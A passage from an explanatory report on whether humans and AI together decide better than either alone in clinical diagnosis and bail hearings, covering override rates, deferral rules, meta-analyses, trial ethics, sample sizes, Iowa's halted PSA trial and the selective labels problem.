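Campagner and colleagues turn the comparison of corrections with spoiled cases into a theorem. Suppose that people never change an answer on which they and the AI agree. Human with AI is then complementary exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- When the final decision sides with the human against the AI, the human is right more often than not.
- When the final decision sides with the AI against the human, the AI is right more often than not.

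If the AI is stronger than the human, the condition about siding with the human is enough by itself. In the thousand-case example, that condition is that 60 exceeds 45.

They checked the theory against seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The percentages below come from their counts. "Right answers kept" is how often clinicians stuck to a correct first diagnosis when the AI contradicted it, and "wrong answers kept" is how often they stuck to an incorrect one when the AI was right.

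| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76 | 80 | 77 | 91 | 84 | Simulated |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59 | 70 | 66 | 86 | 59 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73 | 83 | 78 | 85 | 63 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78 | 81 | 80 | 85 | 66 | Simulated |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83 | 80 | 84 | 78 | 66 | Simulated |
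| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77 | 73 | 80 | 64 | 23 | Real |
| Spinal X-rays | 79 | 78 | 88 | 90 | 19 | Real |

Augmentation occurred in all seven studies, but complementarity occurred in only three, and in each of those the clinicians started out at least as accurate as the AI. Campagner and colleagues' own counts suggest that the four failures weren't caused by the "dominance trap" they propose, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. In the knee study, clinicians abandoned a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 21 times but kept a wrong diagnosis against the AI's right one 238 times, so they weren't deferring too much. Across the four failures, clinicians kept 86% of the right answers that the AI disputed and 66% of the wrong ones.

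This kind of stubbornness does less harm when the human is more accurate than the AI. At those rates, the team in the thousand-case example scores 78.7%, which is below the AI's 80%. If the accuracies are swapped, so that the human scores 80% alone and the AI 75%, the same rates give the team 81.3%, a joint gain. The ulcerative colitis study seems to be a real example. Its clinicians kept wrong answers about as often as those in the failed studies, but they started out slightly more accurate than the AI, and with its help they scored higher than either had alone.

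Both studies that used a real AI showed complementarity, while four of the five with a simulated AI did not. Clinicians were also much more willing to give up wrong answers in the studies with a real AI. Two studies are too few to tell whether the real AI was the reason, especially since the tasks and clinicians differed too. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the case again. In the colorectal study, clinicians ended up with the right answer 245 times when both their first diagnosis and the AI had been wrong, and they can't have got those answers from the AI. A control group that looked twice without AI would show how much a second look helps.

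### Advice before or after a first judgement

In the most common arrangement, the AI advises and the human decides. A hospital or court then has to choose whether people see the advice at the start or only after committing to their own answer.

Giving the advice afterwards takes extra time and requires a record of the first answer, but it keeps the human's judgement independent and lets a researcher count the opportunity and the override risk directly. However, people may anchor on their first guess, as Schoeffer and colleagues mention. Anchoring would explain many of the wrong answers that clinicians kept in the seven studies.

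Giving the AI's advice at the start is quicker and closer to much real work, in which nobody writes down an unaided decision first. But it risks automation bias. Vaccaro and colleagues note that people often treat an AI's suggestion as a strong guideline and stop looking for further information. A doctor who would have found the right diagnosis unaided may then never think of it, so part of the possible joint gain is lost before the doctor has two diagnoses to compare. Researchers also can't observe what that doctor would have decided alone, so they need a separate unaided group to estimate it.

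### Averaging

Another approach is to let a formula combine the two judgements. If a doctor puts the chance of cancer at 30% and the AI puts it at 50%, the average is 40%. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. For two equally accurate estimates whose errors have correlation r, the average has an error variance of

(1 + r)/2

times that of either estimate. A correlation of 0.4 reduces the variance by 30%, a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by 15%, and a correlation of 1 doesn't reduce it at all.

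Equal weights are a bad idea when one party is much worse. If one party's errors are typically twice as large as the other's and the correlation is 0.4, a simple average has 1.65 times the error variance of the better party alone. Steyvers and colleagues avoid this with a model that estimates how accurate each party is, how closely the two agree and how well each party's confidence predicts its accuracy. People only have to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The model needs past cases that both parties have judged and whose answers are known. Campagner and colleagues cite a theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule based only on the two parties' overall accuracies, such as 75% for the doctor and 80% for the AI, generally can't produce complementarity.

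Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) prove in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* that a team cannot achieve complementarity if its loss is a fixed weighted average of the human's and the AI's losses. The proof covers teams in which errors don't cancel, so it doesn't rule out gains from averaging predictions. Suppose the true risk is 50%, the doctor estimates 30% and the AI estimates 70%. Each is off by 20 points, so the average of their losses is also 20 points, but the average of their predictions is exactly right.

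Averaging has practical drawbacks in hospitals and courts. Doctors and judges mostly give verdicts instead of probabilities, and averaging one yes and one no doesn't settle the decision. Setting bail by a formula that combined a judge's estimate with a risk score would also take the decision away from the judge, so it would probably face the same legal obstacles as using AI alone. The judge could still receive the average as advice, but would then have to decide when to follow it.

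### Deferral

*Deferral* means using a rule to send each case to either the AI or the human. In the thousand-case example, suppose the AI's confidence score is low for 200 cases. It gets 100 of those right, while the human would get 120 right. If the human decides those 200 and the AI decides the other 800, the number of correct decisions rises from 800 to 820. This is only a fifth of what a perfect chooser would gain, but the human has to look at just 200 cases.

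CoDoC, a system developed by researchers at Google, applies this idea to medical images. It compares an existing diagnostic AI's scores and clinicians' decisions with the true diagnoses in past cases, and learns at which scores the AI is more trustworthy than the clinicians. For a new patient, it either accepts the AI's reading or passes the case to the clinicians. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, tested it on past British mammograms against double reading with arbitration. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of false negatives and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives for three of the five commercial AI systems they tried.

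These results came from existing records, so no clinician worked under the rule. Amin and colleagues point out that work on deferral typically treats the human's performance as fixed. But radiologists who receive only the cases that were difficult for the AI may read them differently, for instance because they expect more disease or lose practice with ordinary images. The rule can also go out of date when the software, staff or patients change.

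A deferral rule has to be trained on cases where the truth is known, so selective labels are a problem in the courts. The law is also an obstacle, because the AI alone decides every case the rule leaves with it.

Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that finding a deferral rule that achieves complementarity is computationally infeasible in general, though a good rule may be enough for a hospital.

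### AI as second reader

In breast screening, software can take the place of one of the two radiologists. The programme then needs a rule for disagreements, and the rare disease described by Amin and colleagues shows how much depends on it. Suppose the human and the AI each read images from 100,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged |
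|---|---|---|
| One reader alone | 70 | 999 |
| Flag if either reader does | 91 | 1,988 |
| Flag only if both do | 49 | 10 |

Flagging a person when either reader does finds 21 more sick people than one reader alone, but roughly doubles the false alarms. Flagging only when both readers do removes nearly all the false alarms but misses about half of the sick people. Which rule is better depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

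Screening programmes often send disagreements to a third reader. In this example, the third reader would receive about 2,020 disputed cases, only 42 of which involve people who are ill. If the third reader always sides with the human, the programme finds 70 sick people, as many as the human would have found alone. A third reader who mostly distrusts the AI can therefore lose nearly all the benefit of using it. The benefit also shrinks if the human and the AI miss the same faint tumours. If they miss exactly the same ones, the programme finds 70 sick people under every rule.

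### When an overall gain leaves some people worse off

A team can beat both parties on average and still do worse than the human alone for some patients. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which doctors and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease. There are equal numbers of two kinds of patient, and the figures are the average error in grades:

| | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
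|---|---|---|---|
| Patients of type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Patients of type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| All patients | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Doctors with AI do best overall. They sensibly rely more on the algorithm for type 1 patients and more on their own judgement for type 2 patients. But they still give the algorithm some weight for type 2, where it is worse than they are, so those patients would have been better off with the doctors alone.

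In their model, whenever there is complementarity, the team does not improve on the human for at least one type of patient. They assume that for each type, the team's error lies somewhere between the human's and the AI's. If the team improved on the human for every type, the AI would have to be better than the human for every type. The AI alone would then do at least as well as the team, so there would be no complementarity.

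The proof doesn't show that every joint gain harms an ethnic group, women or older people. A type in the model is a set of cases that are all equally hard for the human and equally hard for the AI. A real group contains many such types, so its average result can improve even if results get worse for some members. The assumption can also fail. In the spinal X-ray study, the team's average error was well below that of either party. Still, a joint gain may harm some groups, and a study that reports only overall accuracy would not reveal this. Evaluators should report the results of all three ways of deciding for each group they have reason to worry about.

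### The average result across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which reported results for humans alone, AI alone and humans with AI. They expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, so that they could average results measured on different scales. On average, humans with AI scored 0.64 higher than humans alone, which is augmentation, but 0.23 lower than the better of the two alone, so they did not achieve complementarity.

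The result depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. The two together beat both the human alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when the human was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, one of the researchers, suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be true, but the seven clinical studies suggest a simpler explanation, which is that people tend to stick to their own answers, and this does less damage when those answers are better.

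The gain over humans alone is less impressive than it looks, because when the AI is more accurate, people can improve just by copying it. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why anyone would involve a human in that case, other than for legal and ethical reasons.

The average loss against the better party should also be interpreted with caution. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the average mostly concerns advice. Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their small average gain could easily have been chance. Results also varied far more than sampling error could explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. Finally, choosing whichever party scored higher in a small experiment tends to favor the luckier one, which makes the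 team look slightly worse in comparison than it is.

Most of these experiments are also old by AI standards, as the search for studies ended three months after GPT-4's release. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022–23, so the loss seems to have come mainly from earlier experiments.

However, a later synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again. It covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. Humans with AI scored 0.53 above humans alone but 0.35 below the better of the human or the AI alone. This loss is larger than the earlier review's estimate, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so it doesn't show that teams are getting worse. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's own score, so the finding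 about complementarity comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the evidence. Teams did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work, but this comparison was between experiments, so other differences could explain it.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, and a second AI system from a different family checked more. The synthesis leaves out simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it offers little direct evidence about the risk scores that judges use.

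## Ethical and practical limits on experiments with patients and defendants

To find out whether a joint gain occurs in real hearings and clinics, researchers have to change what some judges or doctors see, and defendants or patients bear the consequences. The researchers need permission, then enough cases to detect a plausible effect, then months or years of follow-up, during which the software may change and the professionals learn from it. Politicians can also stop a study before it produces a result, as they did in Iowa.

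### Equipoise

An ethics board will want to know whether there is *equipoise*, which means real uncertainty about which option in a trial is better. A doctor who knows that a drug works shouldn't leave it to chance whether a patient gets it. Jim Greiner, who directs the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard, applies the idea to bail in Harvard Law School's *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice*. He argues that when nobody knows whether a risk score helps, randomly assigning a defendant to a hearing with or without one does the defendant no harm.

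This argument is a little too simple, because a bail decision affects more people than the defendant. If a score leads judges to release more people and crime rises slightly, researchers may be unsure whether that is an improvement, since it depends on how bad each kind of error is. Most defendants, however, would prefer to be in the group whose judges see the score. Greiner's argument still works for the PSA if nobody can predict whether judges who see it will jail more people or fewer. It would be much weaker for a tool that researchers already expected to increase detention.

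Random assignment may sometimes be fair even without equipoise. In *Public Policy Experiments Without Equipoise*, MacKay and Cohn (2023) examine the argument that a lottery is a fair way to share out something scarce, even if everyone expects it to help. Greiner makes this argument about lawyers in eviction cases, where there aren't enough for every tenant. It applies less well to software, since showing a score to one more judge costs almost nothing. It does apply when using the software requires something scarce, such as staff to prepare the reports or train the doctors.

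### Consent and when a board may waive it

Patients in a drug trial normally agree to take part, but in a trial of decision support it is less clear whom to ask. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the person who receives the AI's help is often not the person whose outcome the researchers measure. For example, a radiologist can agree to use the software, but the woman whose scan it reads bears the consequences.

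Under the Common Rule, the main US rules on human research, an ethics board may waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver, and doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. The rules add a condition about identifiable data, and researchers should inform people afterwards where appropriate. A comparison of two acceptable ways of reading mammograms could plausibly qualify. Researchers may also want a waiver for scientific reasons, because people who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse.

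Bail hearings are a harder case. Someone in custody who will learn within minutes whether they are going home cannot easily refuse a request from anyone who seems connected with the court. It is also debatable whether the risk is minimal. Three weeks in jail is a serious harm, but the defendant could be jailed with or without the study, so the answer depends largely on whether the board counts the whole risk or only the risk the study adds.

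Federal rules on research with prisoners cover people detained before arraignment, trial or sentencing. The ethics board must include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners, and the rules allow only certain kinds of research. They apply to research that the federal health department conducts or funds, so a privately funded experiment may fall outside them. The rules protect a group that researchers exploited in the past, but they don't cover the use of a tool outside research. If the rules make an experiment impossible, a court can still use the untested tool on the same defendants.

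### Equal treatment and independent judges

In a randomized trial of a risk score, the judge may see a score for only one of two defendants with the same record and the same charge. Latzer and Kirby (1980), in *Is Experimental Design Constitutional?*, discuss the objections that such experiments deny some people equal access to a programme and that random selection is arbitrary. One reply they record is that the justice system has no obligation to provide the programme. That is more convincing for a rehabilitation course than for a risk score, which may hurt the defendant who gets one. A better reply is probably that random assignment gives every defendant the same chance of getting a score, whereas without a trial, whether the judge sees one often depends on the county where the police arrested the defendant.

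Samaha observes in the *William and Mary Law Review* that courts condemn rulings made by coin toss but commonly use lotteries to assign cases to judges. Because judges differ in competence and ideology, those lotteries determine some outcomes. An experiment that randomizes what a judge sees but leaves the decision to the judge is closer to the lottery than to the coin toss.

Researchers still need to persuade judges and lawyers. The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) describes how the Harvard lab, preparing for its trial in Dane County, held many conversations with judicial officials to assure them that the study wouldn't interfere with due process or equal protection. Public defenders worried that an algorithm was replacing judges, so the lab explained that judges could ignore the recommendation. The lab also needed data from five databases, kept in different offices for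 different purposes.

A committee of judges, scholars and lawyers appointed by Chief Justice Warren Burger had already examined the ethics and law of such trials in the Federal Judicial Center's *Experimentation in the Law* (1981).

### Why AI alone is usually missing

Researchers can change what a judge sees and still let the judge decide, but a trial group in which the AI decides alone would require taking the decision away from the judge. The law often forbids this, and even where it is legal, few doctors would stand by after noticing a tumour that the software had missed. Most trials therefore compare people working alone with people assisted by AI. This tests augmentation (whether people decide better with AI than without it) but not complementarity (whether people and AI together do better than either alone).

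The researchers can still work out what the AI would have decided in each case. This is enough to score the AI alone if the true outcome becomes known regardless of the decision. Otherwise, outcomes are missing in cases where the human and the AI disagree, and those cases determine which of them is better. Researchers also can't learn from hypothetical decisions how people would behave if the AI actually made them. Patients might avoid a clinic where no doctor reads the scan, and doctors who later receive the results might check them more carefully.

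The Practice describes another of the lab's studies, which comes closer to a full experiment. A lawyer talks to a victim of intimate partner violence and judges whether she needs a lawyer to represent her or only self-help materials. A coin toss then decides whether the lawyer's judgement stands. If it doesn't, a second toss chooses between representation and the materials. Some people therefore get the option the lawyer did not choose, and the researchers can see how they fare. A legal aid office can defend this because it can't represent everyone anyway. No court should agree to an equivalent study of bail, because it would jail some people whom the judge wanted to release.

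Diabetic eye screening is an exception. American clinics are already allowed to let authorised software detect the disease on its own, so researchers there could randomly assign patients to a specialist, to the software, or to a specialist who sees the software's output.

### The case for randomising in court

In *Overcoming Obstacles to Experiments in Legal Practice*, Lynch, Greiner and Cohen (2020) argue that lawyers and judges often fail to study their own practices and are particularly averse to randomised trials. They blame both cultural and practical barriers. Greiner (2019) compares law today with American medicine in the 1930s, when physicians relied on instinct and on dubious claims from drug companies. Over the next forty years, physicians learned to base treatment on randomised trials, and he hopes that law will make the same change.

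Refusing to run a trial doesn't keep defendants from being scored, because courts already use risk scores. A county that introduces them without a trial still changes what happens to defendants without their consent, and it can't tell afterwards whether the change did any good. The Appeal's *New data suggests risk assessment tools have little impact on pretrial incarceration* reports on a project based on interviews with officials in jurisdictions that use such tools. About two-thirds of the jurisdictions didn't track how the tools affected their jail populations.

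Medical trials are an imperfect model for trials in court. A patient takes a drug for their own benefit and can usually decline it, while a court detains a defendant by force for other people's benefit. A trial that is too small or stops early also exposes people to an experiment but produces little evidence. Without a randomised trial, a county could still publish its release rates, missed court dates and rearrests before and after it adopts a tool. This comparison would give only weak evidence, because policing, the economy or the bail rules may change at the same time, but it would be better than having no record.

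On balance, Greiner and his colleagues have the stronger argument when a trial randomizes only whether a judge sees a score. The judge still makes the decision, and each defendant gets a kind of hearing that some county already considers acceptable. Their argument doesn't justify letting a formula set bail by itself, because defendants are entitled to a judge.

### How many people a trial needs

To compare two rates, such as the shares of correct decisions with and without AI, researchers can estimate the number of people needed in each group as

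n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level), which makes z₁ equal to 1.96. They usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power), which makes z₂ equal to 0.84. The squared sum, (z₁ + z₂)², is then about 7.85.

Suppose that 2 women in 1,000 develop a cancer between screening rounds, and researchers hope that AI will reduce this to 1.6. A trial would need about 176,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the two-sided 5% significance level. A trial the size of MASAI, with about 53,000 in each group, would have only about a one-in-three chance.

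Recorded cases need far smaller numbers, because researchers can choose cases in which the right answer is often in doubt. To detect a rise from 80% to 85% correct, a study needs about 900 judgements in each group. But this assumes that the judgements are independent, and 50 judgements by the same doctor are not. A careful doctor will be right more often on all of them. If each doctor judges m cases and the answers correlate at ρ, the researchers must multiply the sample by

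1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 50 cases per doctor and a correlation of 0.05, this is 3.45, so the study needs about 3,100 judgements in each group.

| Difference to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2.0 against 1.6 events per 1,000 people | 176,000 people |
| 80% against 85% correct, independent judgements | 900 judgements |
| 80% against 85% correct, 50 cases per doctor, ρ = 0.05 | 3,100 judgements, from 63 doctors |
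| 80% against 81.5% correct, independent judgements | 10,800 judgements |

The last row is the joint gain from the thousand-case example, where AI alone scored 80% and the team 81.5%. A team's improvement over the human alone (augmentation) is often larger than its improvement over the better of the human and the AI (complementarity), so a study may have plenty of cases to detect augmentation but far too few to detect complementarity. Scoring the AI on the same cases the humans judge can reduce the number needed.

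More cases can't fully make up for a shortage of doctors. If the correlation between judgements by the same doctor is 0.05, one doctor who judges 50 cases provides as much information as 14 or 15 independent judgements, and no number of cases will raise this above 20. The study therefore needs at least 46 doctors in each group, however many cases each one judges. Recruiting that many is expensive in a common speciality, and in a rare one it may require a large share of a country's specialists.

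A study needs fewer doctors if each one judges some cases with the AI and others without it, because differences in skill between doctors then cancel out. If the AI helps every doctor equally, about 35 doctors are enough for the whole study, compared with 126 in two separate groups. However, this design assumes that using the AI on one case doesn't change how the doctor judges the next.

### Slow results and fast models

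Court cases take months to finish and tumours take time to appear, so trials are slow. The Dane County trial was already assigning cases in 2017, but the summary of its final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), is dated January 2024. That delay does little harm when the tool is a fixed formula like the PSA, but it is a serious problem for language models. A four-year trial that started with GPT-4 on its release in March 2023 would finish in 2027, long after better models had come out.

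Researchers can freeze the model for the length of the trial, but they may then learn about a product that nobody uses any more. If they let the company update it, they test a mixture of versions, and doctors may keep distrusting the software for errors it has stopped making. A hospital could also evaluate a policy, such as giving doctors whichever version is current. That answers the hospital's question fairly well, but a change in the results could come from the model or from the doctors.

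Some results of a trial can remain useful after the AI model is replaced. If researchers record how often doctors override the AI when it is right and when it is wrong, they can run a new version on the stored cases and estimate how well doctors would perform with it. This estimate assumes that doctors would override the new version at the same rates. People adjust their trust to the errors they see, so researchers should check the estimate with a small new trial before relying on it.

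### What deciders learn during the trial

A judge who regularly sees PSA scores may start to give more weight to earlier missed court dates even in cases without a score. Those cases then no longer show how the judge would decide without the tool's influence, so the trial will understate the tool's effect. Statisticians call this *spillover* between cases.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, show how the design of a trial can itself change a judge's behaviour. They give each judge a responsiveness, J, which is the chance of following a recommendation that differs from what the judge would otherwise have done. In their first model, J grows with the share of earlier cases that came with a recommendation:

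J (next case) = b + f(share of earlier cases with a recommendation)

where b is the judge's starting point and f is a function describing how much exposure adds. Suppose that recommendations differ from a judge's own inclination in 30% of cases, and that the judge likes to be consistent and follows the tool only once it accompanies more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows it in half of the cases will find no effect. If the court then adopts the tool for everyone, 30% of the decisions will change.

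Judges can also become less responsive to the tool. Raji and Liu model a judge who can act on only so many high-risk flags and stops responding when there are too many, so the result depends on where the researchers set the threshold. They also model a judge who notices the tool's errors and loses trust in it. The paper combines these models with simulations based on data from Dane County, so it shows what could go wrong in a trial but doesn't establish that it did. According to Wang and Baiocchi, the researchers who analysed the Dane County trial looked for spillover between cases and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

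Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with behaviour that changes over repeated use. They define separate effects for different stages of use. Here is an invented example:

| Doctor | Correct |
|---|---|
| Has never used the AI | 75% |
| Uses it for the first time | 80% |
| Has used it for months and still has it | 77% |
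| Has used it for months and has just lost it | 72% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, here 5 points. The *habituation effect* is the change in that gain after months of use, here a loss of 3 points, perhaps because the doctor has stopped checking. The *global effect* is the sum of the two, a gain of 2 points, which is what a hospital gets if it adopts the AI permanently. The *skilling effect* is the change in the doctor's unaided performance after months of use, here a loss of 3 points.

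Suppose doctors in a trial use the AI in alternate cases, and this is enough exposure to produce the same habits. The measured gain would be 5 points, from 72% without the AI to 77% with it. That is more than double the real gain, because part of the difference comes from the AI having made the doctors worse at working without it.

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to separate these effects. Some doctors always have the AI and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different, randomly chosen times, and others start with it and lose it at different times. On any given day, researchers can compare new users with doctors who have never had the AI, long-standing users with new ones, and doctors who have just lost it with those who never had it. The design assumes that doctors don't influence one another. It also needs many decision-makers, so it would not have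 worked in Dane County, where one commissioner handled most of the hearings.

Researchers also cannot hide from judges or doctors whether they have an AI's advice. People who know they are in the AI group may try harder, or be more careful because they expect someone to check. Researchers can at least keep whoever grades the outcomes from knowing which group a case belongs to. They can also give the control group the same background information without the score. If a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report includes a summary of the defendant's record, that summary may be what helps the judge, rather than the score.

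### What happened in Iowa

Polk County, which includes Des Moines, began using the PSA in January 2018. The same Harvard lab designed a randomised trial there and another in Linn County. Griffin, Greiner and colleagues (2018) describe the plan in *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment*. In Polk County, judges would see the score if the booking number was even. In Linn County, they would see it if the defendant's identification number in the state's corrections system was even, so that someone arrested twice would stay in the same group. Assignment would run for two years, and the researchers would then follow the cases for another two. They warned at the start that credible results would take three or four years.

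Within four months, Gary Worthan, a Republican representative in the state legislature, added a clause to a budget bill that would end the pilot at once. Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported that he worried about the release of people who commit major crimes and objected that legislators weren't "privy to the computer program". Linn County put its plans on hold. Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds veto spares Polk County justice reform program* (2018) adds that Worthan admitted talking to people in the bail bond business, which loses customers when judges release more people without bail.

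Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed the clause on 1 June 2018 but ordered state agencies to end the pilot on 31 December. She wrote in her message, in the record of the Iowa House of Representatives (2018), that the state should suspend the tool until the data could be analysed, and that new legislation should follow if the research supported it. But the deadline made that research impossible. Linn County started in July, with less than six months left. Iowa Public Radio's *Pretrial Risk Assessments Continue; Research Effort Cut Short* (2018) quotes the Arnold Foundation, which had created the PSA and was supporting the study, as now calling the study "a short-term program evaluation".

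At the foundation's request, the lab reported in December anyway. It found no credible evidence that the PSA raised or lowered detention, missed court dates or new crime, and it declined to endorse its own figures. The researchers mainly blamed small samples, but sample size was probably not their worst problem in Polk County. The report gives two counts of completed cases there, 4,266 and 5,233. If a hypothetical 20% of defendants miss a court date, either count is enough to detect a change of a little over three percentage points.

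The greater difficulty was that only the quick cases had finished in time for the report. Griffin and colleagues expected these to involve lighter charges and shorter criminal records, so the results might not apply to serious cases. The finished cases in the two groups also may not have been comparable, even though all the cases had been randomised. People in jail have a reason to settle their cases quickly, so if the PSA changed who stayed in jail, it also changed which cases finished early.

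The lab asked the state to let the trial finish. Instead, section 5 of the Iowa General Assembly's *Senate File 615* (2019) banned the PSA from pretrial hearings until the legislature specifically authorised it. Reynolds vetoed another part of the bill and approved the rest, according to her letter in the Iowa Governor's Office's *Senate File 615* (2019). The researchers do not appear to have published any later results from Iowa.

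Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*, an openly critical account, blames the bail industry. Iowa's largest bail bond company hired lobbyists before the 2018 session, and its owner gave $10,100 to the governor's campaign and $28,050 to Republican legislators that election cycle. This is suggestive, but it doesn't prove why anyone voted as they did. Worthan's complaint about secrecy was weak, since the PSA's nine factors were public and a Democratic colleague pointed out that courts presented the assessments openly. The state stopped the Harvard study before it could provide data that the tool's supporters wanted. Drew Klein of Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that wanted to keep the tool, says in the same article that he had looked for data to persuade the governor's staff, but "Unfortunately, the Harvard study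 failed to provide that data."

The ban named only the PSA. In January 2026, seven representatives introduced *House File 2222* in the Iowa General Assembly, which would let courts order a risk assessment for some defendants. The House sent it to the Public Safety committee on 30 January, according to FastDemocracy's *HF 2222* (2026). Even if the bill passed, the state would still lack the evidence that Reynolds asked for in 2018.

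### Designs that ease the obstacles

Randomising individual cases requires the fewest people and lets a single court run a trial. Assigning cases by odd and even numbers is crude, because staff can tell in advance which group the next case will join. In Dane County, the software suppressed the odd-numbered reports automatically, which helps, but a random number drawn after the clerk has registered the case would be safer. If spillover is the main worry, researchers can also randomise the share of each judge's cases that include the score. Raji and Liu discuss a two-level design like this, in which some judges might see the score in a quarter of their cases and others in three-quarters. If the two groups of judges respond differently, a half-and-half trial would have misled the researchers.

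Researchers can avoid most of the spillover by randomising whole clusters, such as judges or hospitals, but they then need a larger sample. With 1,000 patients per hospital, a correlation of only 0.001 between the outcomes of patients in the same hospital doubles the required sample. The cancer trial above would then need about 352,000 women in each group.

Randomising start dates is easier to defend politically, since every court or hospital eventually gets the tool. Iowa could have done this. Radio Iowa's *New assessment now being used to help with bond decisions in court* (2018) quotes an official who said the plan was to use the PSA statewide and that four counties had gone first. A lottery could have set the order for the rest. Researchers would then have had to separate the tool's effect from other changes over time, and the legislature could still have stopped them, but more counties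 would have contributed evidence before it did.

Silent running means that the software processes every real case and stores its output where the doctor or judge can't see it. Nobody's treatment changes, so permission is much easier to get, though researchers still need access to the data. Once the correct answer to a case is known, they can score the human and the AI separately and count how often each is right when the other is wrong. Hospitals can also check a new model this way before it replaces an old one. Silent running can't show how people will use the advice. Before it starts, the team should decide what to do if the hidden output flags a tumour that the radiologist has missed.

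Where nobody may withhold the tool or force anyone to use it, researchers can randomise *encouragement*, such as training or a reminder. Suppose that encouraged doctors consult the AI in 60% of cases and get 82% right, while the others consult it in 20% and get 80% right. Encouragement raised use by 40 points and accuracy by 2, so the estimated effect of using the AI is

2 / 0.40 = 5 percentage points

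This holds only if the reminder improves decisions by no other route, and the estimate applies to the cases in which the reminder made the difference. The study also needs about 6,000 independent judgements in each group instead of 900, because it has to detect a change of 2 points instead of 5. But the reminder leaves judges and doctors as free as before. This matters in courts like those in Scott County, Iowa, where, according to Bleeding Heartland, judges followed the PSA's recommendation only 35% of the time in the first few months.

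## Judging decisions when some outcomes are never seen

Even a completed study is missing some outcomes, because a court never learns what the people it jailed would have done if released. This is known as the selective labels problem. It matters a great deal for any comparison with AI alone, because an algorithm would release some of the people whom judges jailed.

Doctors create a similar gap when they choose whom to test. If a doctor sends a patient with chest pain home without a heart test, the hospital has no result to show whether that was wise. Unlike a court, a hospital can see its false positives, because needless tests come back negative, but it may never hear about the patients who needed a test and didn't get one. Court records don't show who was jailed needlessly, though they do reveal many false negatives, because police arrest some of the people the court releases.

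### Why a good score on released defendants can mislead

Suppose 400 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 200 who have a relative in the courtroom promising to bring them back, and jails the rest. Of those released, 20 (10%) miss a court date. Of those jailed, 100 would have missed one if released. An algorithm that learns from the released defendants will estimate a 10% risk for this kind of file, and a test on other released defendants will confirm that figure. If the court then lets the algorithm release all 400, 120 of them will miss court instead of the predicted 40.

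The judge might instead have jailed the same 200 people for a bad reason, such as looking scruffy. If looks have nothing to do with risk, only 20 of them would have missed court, and the algorithm's estimate is right. The court's records are identical in both cases, so more data on released defendants can't show which one is true.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, likewise argue that the AUC, the usual measure of how well a tool sorts people by risk, doesn't show whether an algorithm could improve on judges' decisions. Their algorithm had an AUC of 0.707 among released defendants in New York. Even an excellent algorithm couldn't have improved on the judges if they had already jailed exactly the riskiest people, whereas even a poor one could have if they had released people at random.

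Filling in each jailed defendant's unseen outcome with the average outcome of released people with similar files would repeat the algorithm's mistake in the example of the relatives.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

*Contraction*, a method from *The Selective Labels Problem* by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), avoids guessing the missing outcomes. It works only if a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random and the judges differ in how often they release defendants.

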